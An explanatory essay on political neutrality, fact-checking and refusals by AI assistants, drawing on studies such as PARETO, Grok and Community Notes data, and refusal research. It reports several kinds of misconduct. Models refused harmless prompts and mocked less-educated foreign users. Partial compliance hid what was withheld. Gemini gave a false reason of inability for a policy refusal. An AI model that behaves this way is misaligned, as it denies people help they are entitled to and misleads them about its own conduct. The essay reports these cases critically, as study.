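One proposed way to judge whether an answer takes sides is to ask people on both sides whether they approve of it. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define a neutral answer to a controversial question as one that both sides approve of as much as possible and about equally. They tested the idea on 20 American disputes, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers, with 7,434 participants, and released the data as PARETO.

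Their definition starts by discarding any answer that another answer beats. If some alternative pleases one side more and the other side at least as much, there is no reason to keep the original. The answers that survive make up the *Pareto frontier*, written P. On the frontier, nobody can please one side more without pleasing the other less. The *maximum equal approval* answer, y*, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides:

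y* = arg min |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|, for y in P

Here s₁(y) and s₂(y) are each side's average approval of an answer y, and "arg min" means the answer with the smallest gap.

For each issue, the researchers took ten questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some heated. Five models answered each question in their default style. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side, and a balanced answer that gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence on the trade-offs. Participants gave their position on an issue, read one answer without knowing which model wrote it, and rated how much they approved of it. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strongly disapprove) to 1 (strongly approve).

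| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, conservative view | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT, liberal view | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Stray and colleagues applied the definition issue by issue, but these averages illustrate it. Grok's default answers and the balanced answers both have a gap of 0.01, but Grok's are not on the frontier because both sides like the balanced answers better. Claude's default answers are on the frontier because no other answers in the table do at least as well with both sides, but their gap is 0.06, so the balanced answers best fit the definition. Across the 20 issues, the balanced answers were the maximum equal approval answer 60%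 of the time, compared with at most 15% for any other kind of answer.

The gap in approval for balanced answers was below 5% on average. Both conservatives and liberals rated balanced answers only about 8% lower than answers that gave just their own side's view. Conservatives rated the balanced answer 0.68 and the conservative one 0.74, and liberals rated the balanced answer 0.69 and the liberal one 0.75.

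On average, liberals liked the models' default answers better than conservatives did, except for Grok's, which the two groups liked almost equally. Liberals preferred Grok's answers on abortion, and conservatives preferred them on deportation. On school vouchers and hate speech, conservatives liked most models' default answers better than liberals did.

Balanced answers scored slightly below 0.75, where 0.75 means "agree" with the statement "I approve of this AI response" and 0.5 means neither agree nor disagree. On some issues they scored lower still. Conservatives' approval was 26% lower for a balanced answer on abortion than for one that took their side, and liberals' was 14% lower on moving money from the police to social services. One participant objected to the balanced answer on school vouchers because they thought the question did not have two sides.

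Hiding the models' names was sensible for comparing answers, but it excluded the problem that DiGiuseppe and Robison studied. A Republican who likes an anonymous answer might like it less if it were labeled as ChatGPT's. Participants also rated answers to other people's questions. Someone who angrily asks her own question may have less patience with a paragraph presenting the other side, and default answers to heated questions did get lower ratings.

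### A news chatbot for conspiracy believers

Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, predicted that people who believe conspiracy theories would reject a chatbot that shows them mainstream news, but found the reverse. They built a simple program called Infobot that displayed eight headlines about climate change, four supporting climate action and four opposing it. Two of the opposing articles alleged a secret agenda. Participants chose at least four headlines and read a short summary of each.

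The first study compared people with strong and weak belief in conspiracies in general. The two groups held similar views on whether humans cause global warming, so the researchers ran a second study that selected people by their belief in conspiracies about climate change.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Study 1, weak belief (93 people) | Study 1, strong belief (84) | Study 2, weak belief (35) | Study 2, strong belief (23) |
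|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot | 4.39 | 5.48 | 4.54 | 5.54 |
| Intention to use one like it | 4.05 | 5.86 | 4.91 | 6.09 |

These differences are large, but they do not show that balance caused the trust. Dubey and colleagues did not compare Infobot with a one-sided version, and they told participants beforehand that news chatbots present a balanced selection. Conspiracy believers might have trusted any chatbot that included their views, or any new source that wasn't a newspaper. Some people also tend to agree with any survey statement, which would raise their scores for both conspiracy belief and trust.

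People could trust the chatbot without reading much of what it offered. In the first study, the two groups chose mainstream articles about equally often, but the believers spent less time on three of the four. They averaged 13 seconds on one of these, compared with 30 for everyone else. They also spent less time on one article opposing climate action, so they may have skimmed more in general. Dubey and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed.

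### When balance misleads

Infobot gave articles calling climate change a hoax the same space as articles based on mainstream science. This is *false balance*, treating a settled question as open by giving both answers equal standing. Shreya Dubey, interviewed for *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026), points out that scientists do not seriously dispute climate change and warns that the feature that made the chatbot appealing could legitimise misinformation.

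Maximum equal approval would reward false balance if a developer applied it to factual questions. Suppose an assistant can tell parents either the truth, that large studies have found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, or the falsehood that experts are divided. Supporters of vaccination rate the true answer 0.85 and sceptics rate it 0.30, while both groups rate the false one 0.55. Both answers are on the frontier because neither gets a higher rating from both groups, and the rule selects the false one because the two groups rate it equally. A more tactful version of the true answer might score 0.80 with supporters and 0.45 with sceptics, but it would still lose.

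Stray and colleagues accept that people can approve of an answer that isn't true, so they chose issues such as whether people favour carbon taxes, not whether the climate is changing. They also expect their rule to discourage falsehood, because each side will mark down an answer that makes a misleading case for the other. That could work where opponents know the subject well. But Costello and colleagues found that people rated GPT-4o about equally unbiased whether it was promoting conspiracy theories or debunking them, so readers often can't recognise a misleading argument. And neither side will object to a mistaken belief that both share.

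Another reason to include unpopular views is that a group whose views are never heard may turn against democratic debate altogether. Stray and colleagues would therefore include a view once enough people hold it, with exceptions such as incitement to violence. This argument is persuasive for views about what a country should do. When people hold a mistaken belief about a vaccine, an assistant can give them a hearing by stating the belief fairly and explaining why they hold it, and still tell them it is wrong.

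Most political questions involve disputes about both evidence and values. Whether schools should require the MMR vaccine depends on the risks of the vaccine and of measles, but also on how far the state may overrule a family. An honest answer to a parent who asks would say plainly that the vaccine does not cause autism, then give the best arguments for and against the requirement. A parent who distrusts the health agency would at least see that she can accept its facts without supporting its policy.

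Someone has to decide which parts of a question are settled, and a suspicious user may think the bias comes in there. Stray and colleagues suspect that most disputes about facts are really about which sources to believe. Hall tells Harrison that a true answer may not seem neutral, and that what people now take for a fact may turn out to be false. An assistant can reduce the suspicion by naming the evidence that settles a point and by holding both parties' favourite claims to the same standard.

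A user can partly check for herself whether an assistant is politically balanced. A Democrat who thinks ChatGPT has started favoring Republicans can ask it whether tax cuts pay for themselves, and then whether rent control produces more affordable housing. If it corrects each party's mistake equally directly, she has some evidence that it isn't favoring one of them. The same questions might reveal whether a later version had become partisan, so trust based on this check is partly warranted. But the check tests only for even treatment, so an assistant that was equally wrong about both parties' claims would pass.

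### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a way of measuring political bias in their models. Brookings complains that outsiders cannot tell how the companies developed these tests, whether a model could game them, or whether anyone has audited them. OpenAI, for example, gives little detail about how it wrote its 500 test questions. Stray and colleagues add that both companies look only for a liberal or conservative slant, do not ask people to rate the answers, and never rigorously define terms such as "bias" and "balance".

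The two companies' models also responded differently to Brookings's quizzes. ChatGPT, like most of the chatbots, eventually picked an answer to nearly every question if the researchers insisted. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025 and has since replaced, repeatedly refused. When it did choose, it sometimes said its choice was arbitrary and did not reflect a political opinion. This approach is a defensible way to stay neutral on the morality of abortion, but it would not help a user whose question can be answered with evidence.

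A single score for political slant does not separate disputes about values from questions of fact. A model could improve its score by becoming vague about vaccines, and one that stated the evidence plainly could look biased because one party disputes it. Developers would tell users more by reporting the two separately. For disputes about values, they could publish each side's approval of the answers, as Stray and colleagues do. For questions of fact, they could publish how often the model is right about facts each party finds unwelcome.

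A model's even-handedness needs to be considered alongside its accuracy. Suppose one model is right about 48 of 50 facts that Democrats would rather not hear and 44 of 50 that Republicans would rather not hear, while another is right about 40 of each. The second model is more even-handed, but the first would leave members of both parties better informed.

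## Grok as a fact-checker on X

xAI markets its assistant, Grok, as an alternative to the models that many Republicans suspect of leaning left. People also use Grok to check one another's claims in public on X, the social network that Elon Musk owns. A user who doubts a post replies to it, tags @grok and asks something like "is this true?" Grok then posts an answer underneath, where anyone can read it. According to Indicator, a publication about online deception, this question was the most common message to Grok in the six months after it arrived on X in March 2025.

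Someone who thinks newspapers and professional fact-checkers lie for the other party has a reason to prefer Grok. *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which 22% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats trusted the mass media. Musk criticises many of the outlets that distrustful Republicans object to, so they may consider his assistant benevolent even if they wouldn't consider a newspaper so.

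Grok resembles its rivals more than its marketing suggests. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, found that it still relies on sources Musk has disparaged, such as Wikipedia and Reuters. PsyPost's *Grok’s views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding* describes a small test in which Grok's answers on ten polarising statements were much like those of four other leading models. But Issues & Insights (2026), an opinion site, put 100 questions to several assistants and found that Grok's errors leaned right while the others' leaned left. The site wrote the questions to draw out partisan falsehoods, so the result depends on which answers it counts as partisan falsehoods.

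A user who would never open a Reuters article may believe its facts when she gets them from Grok, but perhaps only because she doesn't know where they came from. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers from early 2026 named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches. If she would trust Grok less after learning that it had used Reuters, her trust depends on not knowing its sources.

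### How often Grok is right

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that X users made between February and September 2025. The requests went to Grok and to Perplexity, a rival assistant with its own account on X. They made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events.

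The researchers compared the bots with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time, so 64% is a fairer target than 100%. Both bots fell significantly short of it. Versions of Grok that developers access through an API came closer, and their agreement with the fact-checkers did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. The Grok account on X was apparently a worse fact-checker than xAI's technology allowed.

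Wack and Warren cite a September 2026 revision of the paper, which covers 188 posts. In it, Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time, so the gap has nearly closed.

When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false, so at least one of them was wrong. Their average error rate on these posts was therefore at least 6.8%, half of 13.6%. The real rate is probably higher, because both bots can make the same mistake.

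Grok is least reliable on breaking news. Mantzarlis writes that it confidently made false statements about American strikes on Iran, Alex Pretti's killing and the attack at Bondi Beach, although most of its verdicts may be right. One cause, according to Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds*, is that Grok bases some answers on public posts by X users, who may be wrong.

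A bot may also be unable to reach better sources. Renée DiResta, who studies election rumours, built a fact-checking bot for the 2026 midterms. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) explains that state and local government websites often block automated programs, so her bot had to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish what officials had already said. Even after a fact-check is published, an assistant can make mistakes. The charity Full Fact found that Grok had falsely attributed a statement to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani. Grok corrected this after Full Fact published its fact-check, but introduced a new error.

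### Contradicting its own supporters

In Renault and colleagues' data, the people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. Users from both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans. Both bots also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, so Grok regularly contradicts the party whose supporters use it more for fact-checks.

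*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* reports a pattern in Community Notes similar to that of the bots. Community Notes users flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. Because a correction appears only when ordinary users of differing views agree on it, this is some evidence against a suspicion Republicans might have, that the bots are repeating the prejudices of professional fact-checkers.

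If a Republican thinks Grok is on her side, its verdict against a Republican claim resembles a Republican's denial of the "death panels" rumour in Berinsky's experiments, because the source seems to have nothing to gain by it. Renault and colleagues tested something close to this in a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity made people's beliefs more accurate, about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. When the researchers named the model, responses to Grok split by party, but responses to Perplexity did not. Presumably Republicans gave Grok's verdicts more weight and Democrats gave them less, which would match the party split in who uses Grok.

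If so, the name somewhat raised Grok's credibility with one party and lowered it with the other, even though the quality of its answers hadn't changed. A Democrat who rejects a correct verdict because it comes from Musk's company makes the same mistake as a Republican who rejects one because it comes from a newspaper.

### Community Notes

X has another way to reach people who distrust experts. Since 2021, volunteers have written short notes that correct posts or add context, with links to sources. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X displays a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. DiResta signed up as a rater in 2022 because she thought people who reject institutional authority might accept a correction from a crowd.

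X's scoring program works out raters' viewpoints from how they rated earlier notes, not from their party membership. It then separates a note's general appeal from its appeal to one side. In a simplified form, it models each rating as

rating = 0.5 + *g* + *v* × *s*

where 1 means "helpful" and 0 means "not helpful", *g* is the note's general appeal, *v* is the rater's viewpoint (−1 or +1) and *s* is the note's slant. Only a high *g* gets a note displayed.

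Suppose 90 raters with viewpoint −1 all find a note helpful and 10 with viewpoint +1 all find it unhelpful. Its average rating is 0.9, enough to win an ordinary vote. But fitting the first group's ratings requires 1 = 0.5 + *g* − *s*, and fitting the second group's requires 0 = 0.5 + *g* + *s*, so *g* is 0 and the note's slant, *s*, accounts for all the support. A note that 80% of each group finds helpful has a lower average, 0.8, but its *g* is 0.3, so it is more likely to appear. The rule resembles Stray and colleagues' maximum equal approval, but X applies it to disputes about facts.

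A partisan rater can block a note because it is slanted or because it is true but unwelcome, and the formula treats both cases the same way. DiResta describes a false claim that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement all disputed it, and people and AI programs wrote notes, but none of the notes passed. In October 2026, NewsGuard reported that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of the false claims about the midterms that NewsGuard found on X (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026). Musk had made at least four of the unflagged claims.

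The rule stops some bad notes. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a draft note that wrongly said an MSNBC video of a Boston protest was years old. X's system never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on them.

### Speed and reach

Wack and Warren examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026, and looked up the notes on each. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers an earlier sample of 169,137 requests of all kinds, from Grok's first three months on X. The two studies can be roughly compared.

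| | Grok | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the questioned posts | Answered at least 83% of requests | 84.4% of posts had no note; 3.3% displayed one |
| Typical speed | 59 seconds after the request | 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok, if a note appeared at all |
| Typical audience | 44 views per reply (2025 sample) | Anyone who sees the post once X displays the note |
| Can confirm that a post is true | Yes | No |

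Grok is much faster than Community Notes and answers far more questions, but its replies sit among hundreds of others, and hardly anyone except the person who asked sees them. A displayed note reaches many more people, though it often appears after most of the post's readers have seen it. Mehrotra (2026), in *X could soon alert you when a post you liked or reposted*, reports that X was working on alerts for people who had engaged with a post before it got a note. The alerts would tell them that the post had misled them, which is the kind of feedback that made people more discerning in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

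The last row of the table is relevant to the problem of people dismissing accurate posts. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% to be true, so if its verdicts are roughly right, about half of these users' questions were about accurate posts. Wack and Warren checked a sample with Perplexity, which agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones among the claims it could resolve. Community Notes contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming that these posts were accurate. Raters found them helpful more often than the notes that flagged posts as misleading (60.6% of ratings against 50.0%), but X's software doesn't display these confirming notes, so Community Notes can't reassure people who wrongly doubt a true post.

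Grok may also be drawing people away from Community Notes. Indicator describes a working paper in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou estimated how many notes, ratings and requests there would have been without Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, all three fell below those estimates. Eight bots now write half of the notes, according to a headline on Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*. AI notes get a verdict only slightly faster than human ones. R Street (2026) found medians of 6.0 and 6.3 hours, presumably because both wait for the same human raters. The raters often called AI notes unnecessary but liked their directness, sourcing and neutral tone.

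### Fact-checking bots of the left and right

Grok differs from Perplexity in its owner, marketing and answers, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of politics. He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two bots from the same OpenAI model for *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*. The left bot searched only left-leaning outlets, such as The Guardian and MSNBC, and the right bot searched only right-leaning ones, such as Fox News and Breitbart. Each had instructions to convey the principles of its side, and both also cited fact-checking organisations where possible.

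The 705 American participants each rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale. They then discussed each headline with a bot and rated the headline again. The bot began each discussion with a verdict. In the first study, 412 people used the left bot for four headlines and the right bot for the other four. In the second, 293 people chose one bot for all eight. The researchers showed participants examples of the outlets each bot used without labelling either bot liberal or conservative, and most participants recognised the bots' politics.

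| Average change in trust in the headline | Study 1, used both bots | Study 2, chose one bot |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, bot said true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, bot said false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, bot said false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, bot said true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Correct verdicts moved people in the right direction whichever bot gave them. The bot's perceived politics made a detectable difference only when the headline was true and suited the other party. In that case, trust rose less among participants who saw the bot as politically distant than among those who saw it as closer to the middle. A bot seen as sharing the participant's politics had no clear advantage over one closer to the middle.

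Wrong verdicts also changed people's trust in headlines. When the bot called a true headline false, trust in it fell by about as much as a correct verdict raised it. Calling a false headline true had a smaller effect. It seems easier to make people doubt a true headline than believe a false one, although people also trusted the true headlines more to begin with, so their trust had further to fall. Participants had to consult the bot before rating the headline again, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who would ignore it.

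In the second study, 88.8% of liberals picked the left bot and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right one. Matching therefore appears to affect which assistant people consult more than what they believe afterwards. It came with a small loss of accuracy, because the right bot labelled 80% to 86% of true headlines correctly, compared with 88% to 91% for the left bot, and was level or slightly behind on false headlines. This gap reflects the lists of outlets used, and different lists might reverse it.

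### A matched assistant or a shared one

A community that distrusts every mainstream assistant may be better off with a slightly less accurate one that its members will use. How much less accurate it can be depends on how much harm wrong answers do. Suppose a shared assistant is right 90% of the time, one matched to the community is right 85% of the time, and people believe whatever they are told. Members take 30 of every 100 questions to the shared assistant and get 27 right answers and 3 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, their net gain is 27 − 12 = 15. They would have to take 60 questions to the matched assistant to gain as much (51 right and 9 wrong, or 51 − 36 = 15). If a wrong answer does only as much harm as a right one does good, about 35 questions would be enough to equal the gain from the shared assistant. Matching is therefore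 easier to defend on topics where wrong answers do little harm, such as celebrity gossip, than on topics such as vaccines.

Giving an AI fact-checker a Republican brand may also be unnecessary. LSE USAPP blog's *AI fact checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025) describes an experiment in which Republicans saw invented social media posts with different kinds of fact-checks, and its title suggests that AI did well without such a brand. Few people use Grok anyway. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 8% of American adults used Grok, compared with 44% for ChatGPT, in a February 2026 survey. Even if all of Grok's users were Republicans, most Republicans would not use it.

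Trust in an AI brand can also change for reasons unrelated to its answers. In the Axios Harris poll, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Axios connects the shift to the change of government and the speed of AI progress. Not every AI company has so large a gap, and Anthropic's was only 1 point, according to The Washington Times (2026).

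Users of matched assistants are also badly placed to notice when their assistants get worse. A conservative is more likely to question a verdict that hurts her party than one that helps it, so a matched assistant could drift towards pleasing her without losing her trust. Such trust is unwarranted by Jacovi and colleagues' test. The company could cause the drift on purpose or by accident, and an assistant can change suddenly, as Grok did in July 2025 when it posted antisemitic content after xAI changed its instructions. Her political opponents would spot the drift sooner, but they would be using a different assistant. If each party has its own fact-checker, each can also cite one that supports it whenever the two disagree, as Grok and Perplexity flatly did on 13.6% of posts.

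A shared assistant is therefore the better default, but it needn't show everyone the same sources. In a study by He and colleagues, bots mostly reached correct verdicts even when they drew their news from partisan outlets. If Fox News and Reuters both report that a court dismissed a case, an assistant can cite Fox News to a reader who trusts it, as long as it gives everyone the same verdict and would cite Reuters if the reader asked.

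X could also apply the Community Notes rule to Grok by asking raters who usually disagree to review a sample of its answers, then publishing the results. Republicans and Democrats would then have the same outside check on Grok. Going by DiResta's experience, many accurate answers about elections would not win approval from both sides, so X would have to label the approved answers as the ones both sides found helpful, not as the true ones.

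## Refusals and who receives them

A *refusal* is an assistant's decision not to answer all or part of a request. It gives the person who asked nothing to check, unlike a wrong verdict from Grok, which they can dispute after looking up the claim. Most refusals come from training. Companies teach their models to turn down requests when an answer could help someone injure people, invade their privacy or commit a crime. An assistant can also decline because it doesn't know the answer.

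A person who is refused an answer often can't tell why. If she trusts the company, she will probably assume that some safety rule applied. If she expects institutions to hide things, the refusal looks like concealment, and if she is used to officials talking down to her, it looks like contempt. Both readings are understandable if doctors have lied to her community. She may then stop asking, so one unnecessary refusal could lead her to miss many correct answers later.

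### Five ways to respond to a risky question

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the United States to rate eight replies each to find out which refusals people mind least. Each participant read a question, such as a request for classic jokes, along with an invented reason for asking it. The reason could be harmless (collecting jokes for a coffee-table book) or malicious (finding jokes that would offend people).

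GPT-4o wrote five replies to each question in advance. A *direct refusal* said only that the assistant couldn't answer. A second refusal explained why, and a third offered help with a related subject. *Partial compliance* gave general information but withheld the risky details. The fifth reply answered in full.

Compared with full answers, every kind of refusal lowered people's ratings of the assistant's helpfulness and openness, their satisfaction, and their willingness to use it again. Partial compliance lowered these ratings less than half as much as direct refusal did, and the other two kinds of refusal fell in between. The reason for asking made almost no difference, and people preferred full answers even when they were playing someone malicious. Developers can therefore use the ratings to choose how an assistant refuses, but not to decide which requests it should refuse.

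Zheng and colleagues defined partial compliance as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague and never mentions that it is leaving anything out. People still rated it as more open than a direct refusal, even though a direct refusal made clear that the assistant was refusing. Goodwill gained this way does not depend on the assistant's honesty, so it is unwarranted by Jacovi and colleagues' test. A suspicious person who notices the vagueness may also feel tricked.

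The replies that declined openly and offered something related come closest to an honest version of the disguised refusals. People liked them less, so an assistant may lose some goodwill by being candid. But these replies also changed the subject, which might be what people disliked.

Zheng and colleagues then looked at how nine models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, respond when nobody tells them which strategy to use. The models used partial compliance less often than other kinds of refusal. Training may be one cause, because *reward models*, which score a model's answers during training, often ranked partial compliance last.

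### What a refusal implies about the person asking

When an assistant gives a reason for refusing, it also assigns responsibility for the refusal. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, built a taxonomy of refusals partly on this idea. The responsibility falls on the assistant if it says it lacks the ability, on whoever wrote its rules if it cites them, and on the person who asked if it calls the request harmful or wrong.

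Researchers sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, which declined 77% of the time. Of these refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited rules and 1% claimed inability. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons 92% of the time, while the older GPT-4o gave no reason 92% of the time. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer.

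Many people who send such requests deserve the criticism. But about 40% of refusals on suicide and self-harm also presented the request as wrong, although clinical guidance tells staff not to judge people who are suicidal or harming themselves. Giving a moral reason for a refusal is also insulting when the model has misread an innocent question. For example, a grandmother might ask which of her tablets could kill a toddler so that she knows which ones to lock away.

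Li and colleagues did not test how people react to each reason. Citing the rules might work best with a distrustful person, because it tells her who made the decision without accusing her of anything. But it might also confirm her belief that the company censors its assistant. Even so, if the refusal comes from a company rule, an honest assistant should say so.

### From hard refusals to safe completions

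OpenAI used to train its models to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either answer it fully or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how this can go wrong. They asked o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, for technical details on igniting a firework compound from a distance. It supplied them when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when it began "Tell me how to". Both versions asked for the same information, so o3 was in effect more helpful to someone who wrote like an engineer.

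For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training so that it judges the answer instead of the request. Each answer to a safety-related request earns a score:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both factors run from 0 to 1. Suppose a full answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a flat refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general answer scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying each pair gives rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general answer. It can also earn helpfulness points by explaining why it won't go further and suggesting alternatives.

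OpenAI calls this approach *safe completions*. When the researchers gave GPT-5 the engineering version of the firework question, it responded that it couldn't provide detailed instructions because they could enable harm, then pointed to fire-safety standards and licensed professionals. This resembles partial compliance, except that its response disclosed that it was leaving something out.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one with each approach, to isolate the effect of the new method. Human reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI was testing its own method, and the reviewers were judging replies to other people's questions, so none of them had just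 been refused an answer they wanted.

### Unequal answers in 2024

A refusal is more insulting if other people get an answer to the same question. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude Opus, which newer models have long since replaced. Each multiple-choice question followed a short biography of an invented user. One was a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston, and another was Alexei, from a small Russian village, who wrote in broken English about fishing and old cars. The questions came from a set of 1,000 on school science and a set of 817 on common misconceptions.

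One comparison used closely matched biographies that differed in education and country.

| Science questions answered correctly | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

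Claude did much worse for the less educated Iranian than for anyone else, while GPT-4 hardly changed. Llama 3 did worse with any biography, including the educated American's, so the distraction of irrelevant text may have caused much of its decline. On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for users who wrote non-native English.

Refusals followed a similar pattern. Claude declined 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% with no biography and 3.0% for less educated Americans. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such increase. The scores in the table count refusals as incorrect, so refusals may account for part of Claude's drop.

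Some of the refusals were insulting. Claude wouldn't tell a user from a Russian village when ovulation occurs, and suggested a subject more in line with his interests. It told another user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Poole-Dayan and colleagues reviewed refusals by hand and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's replies to less educated users and less than 1% of its replies to educated ones.

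In several of the published examples, Claude wrote in broken English itself or talked about "my village". It may have mistaken the biography for a character it was supposed to play, but a user who received one of these replies would have seen only mockery. The biographies were caricatures, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge, and few people introduce themselves like Alexei before asking a question. But an assistant that remembers past conversations can build a similar picture of its user.

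### Whether newer models repeat the pattern

Leading models now refuse so few ordinary questions that a gap like Claude's is unlikely among them. *HealMed* (2026) tested several models on medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o declined 0.44% of them, or about 16 in 3,600, and nearly all of those were in Swahili or Zulu. GPT-5.4 declined about two, and Gemini 3 Flash declined none.

Accuracy also seems to depend less on how people write. For *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models*, Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) had one model reword medical exam questions as different kinds of people might ask them. GPT-5.4-mini got 82.4% right when the questions were worded as someone with low literacy might ask them, and 83.4% when the original questions came with expert instructions on how to reason. But real people with low literacy may leave out facts that the reworded questions kept.

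Smaller models that anyone can download have a more mixed record. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues told 16 of them to adopt identities such as that of a Black or Muslim person. Needless refusals almost disappeared in later versions of Llama and Qwen but increased in Google's Gemma 2. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), Llama 3.1 refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. A related model refused to respond to a user who had only said that Judaism was their heritage.

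In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two newer models to complete sentences about sensitive subjects. Gemma 3 failed to complete them 7.5 percentage points more often for users who said they were Black than for users who said they were white, while Qwen 3 never refused. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures were outright refusals. Most of the others were less blunt responses, such as requests for the full prompt.

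Haq and Saldías conclude that people get better results by writing in African American English than by saying they are Black. But their prompts in African American English also left out the biography, which may explain the improvement. Without a biography, standard English prompts produced 95 of the milder failures and African American English prompts produced 116, compared with 630 for prompts with a Black biography.

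An assistant can also answer a question but give some users less information. In *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026) compared answers to 500 difficult questions with and without a mention of the user's disability. When a user said they were blind and used a screen reader, one model explained the Higgs boson with metaphors and left out nearly all the equations, even though screen readers can handle them. Answers to medical questions changed least.

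The size of this effect is uncertain. The main index counts losses of technical content but not gains, so random differences between two answers also raise it. But answers also became simpler by about 0.9 of a school grade on a readability measure that can move either way. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) similarly found in *Lost in Translation* that 34 models gave somewhat worse help with writing when the request was less fluent. Poor organisation and vocabulary mattered more than misspellings.

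*Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026) is more reassuring. It found no systematic differences by race or ethnicity in the wording of open models' answers to library users, though similarly worded answers may not be equally good. None of these studies repeats the 2024 experiment on a current leading model. The gap in outright refusals is probably much smaller now, but subtler differences remain, at least in smaller models.

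Some differences in treatment are justified. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) found that the same models were consistently less safe for highly vulnerable users, and argued that safety tests should account for who is asking. For example, someone recovering from an eating disorder needs a warning about fasting that other people may not. An assistant can add that warning without assuming she can't understand the biology.

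A person who gets a worse answer than other people can't discover this alone, because she sees only her own conversation. An outside group could send an assistant the same questions with different user biographies and publish how the answers differ.

### Election questions

In March 2024, Google said it was restricting the election questions that Gemini would answer. Gemini responded to questions about the American presidential race with "I'm still learning how to answer this question" and suggested using Google Search. In the taxonomy's terms, it gave inability as the reason for a refusal that was company policy. A voter who read about the policy in the news would have learned that this reason was misleading.

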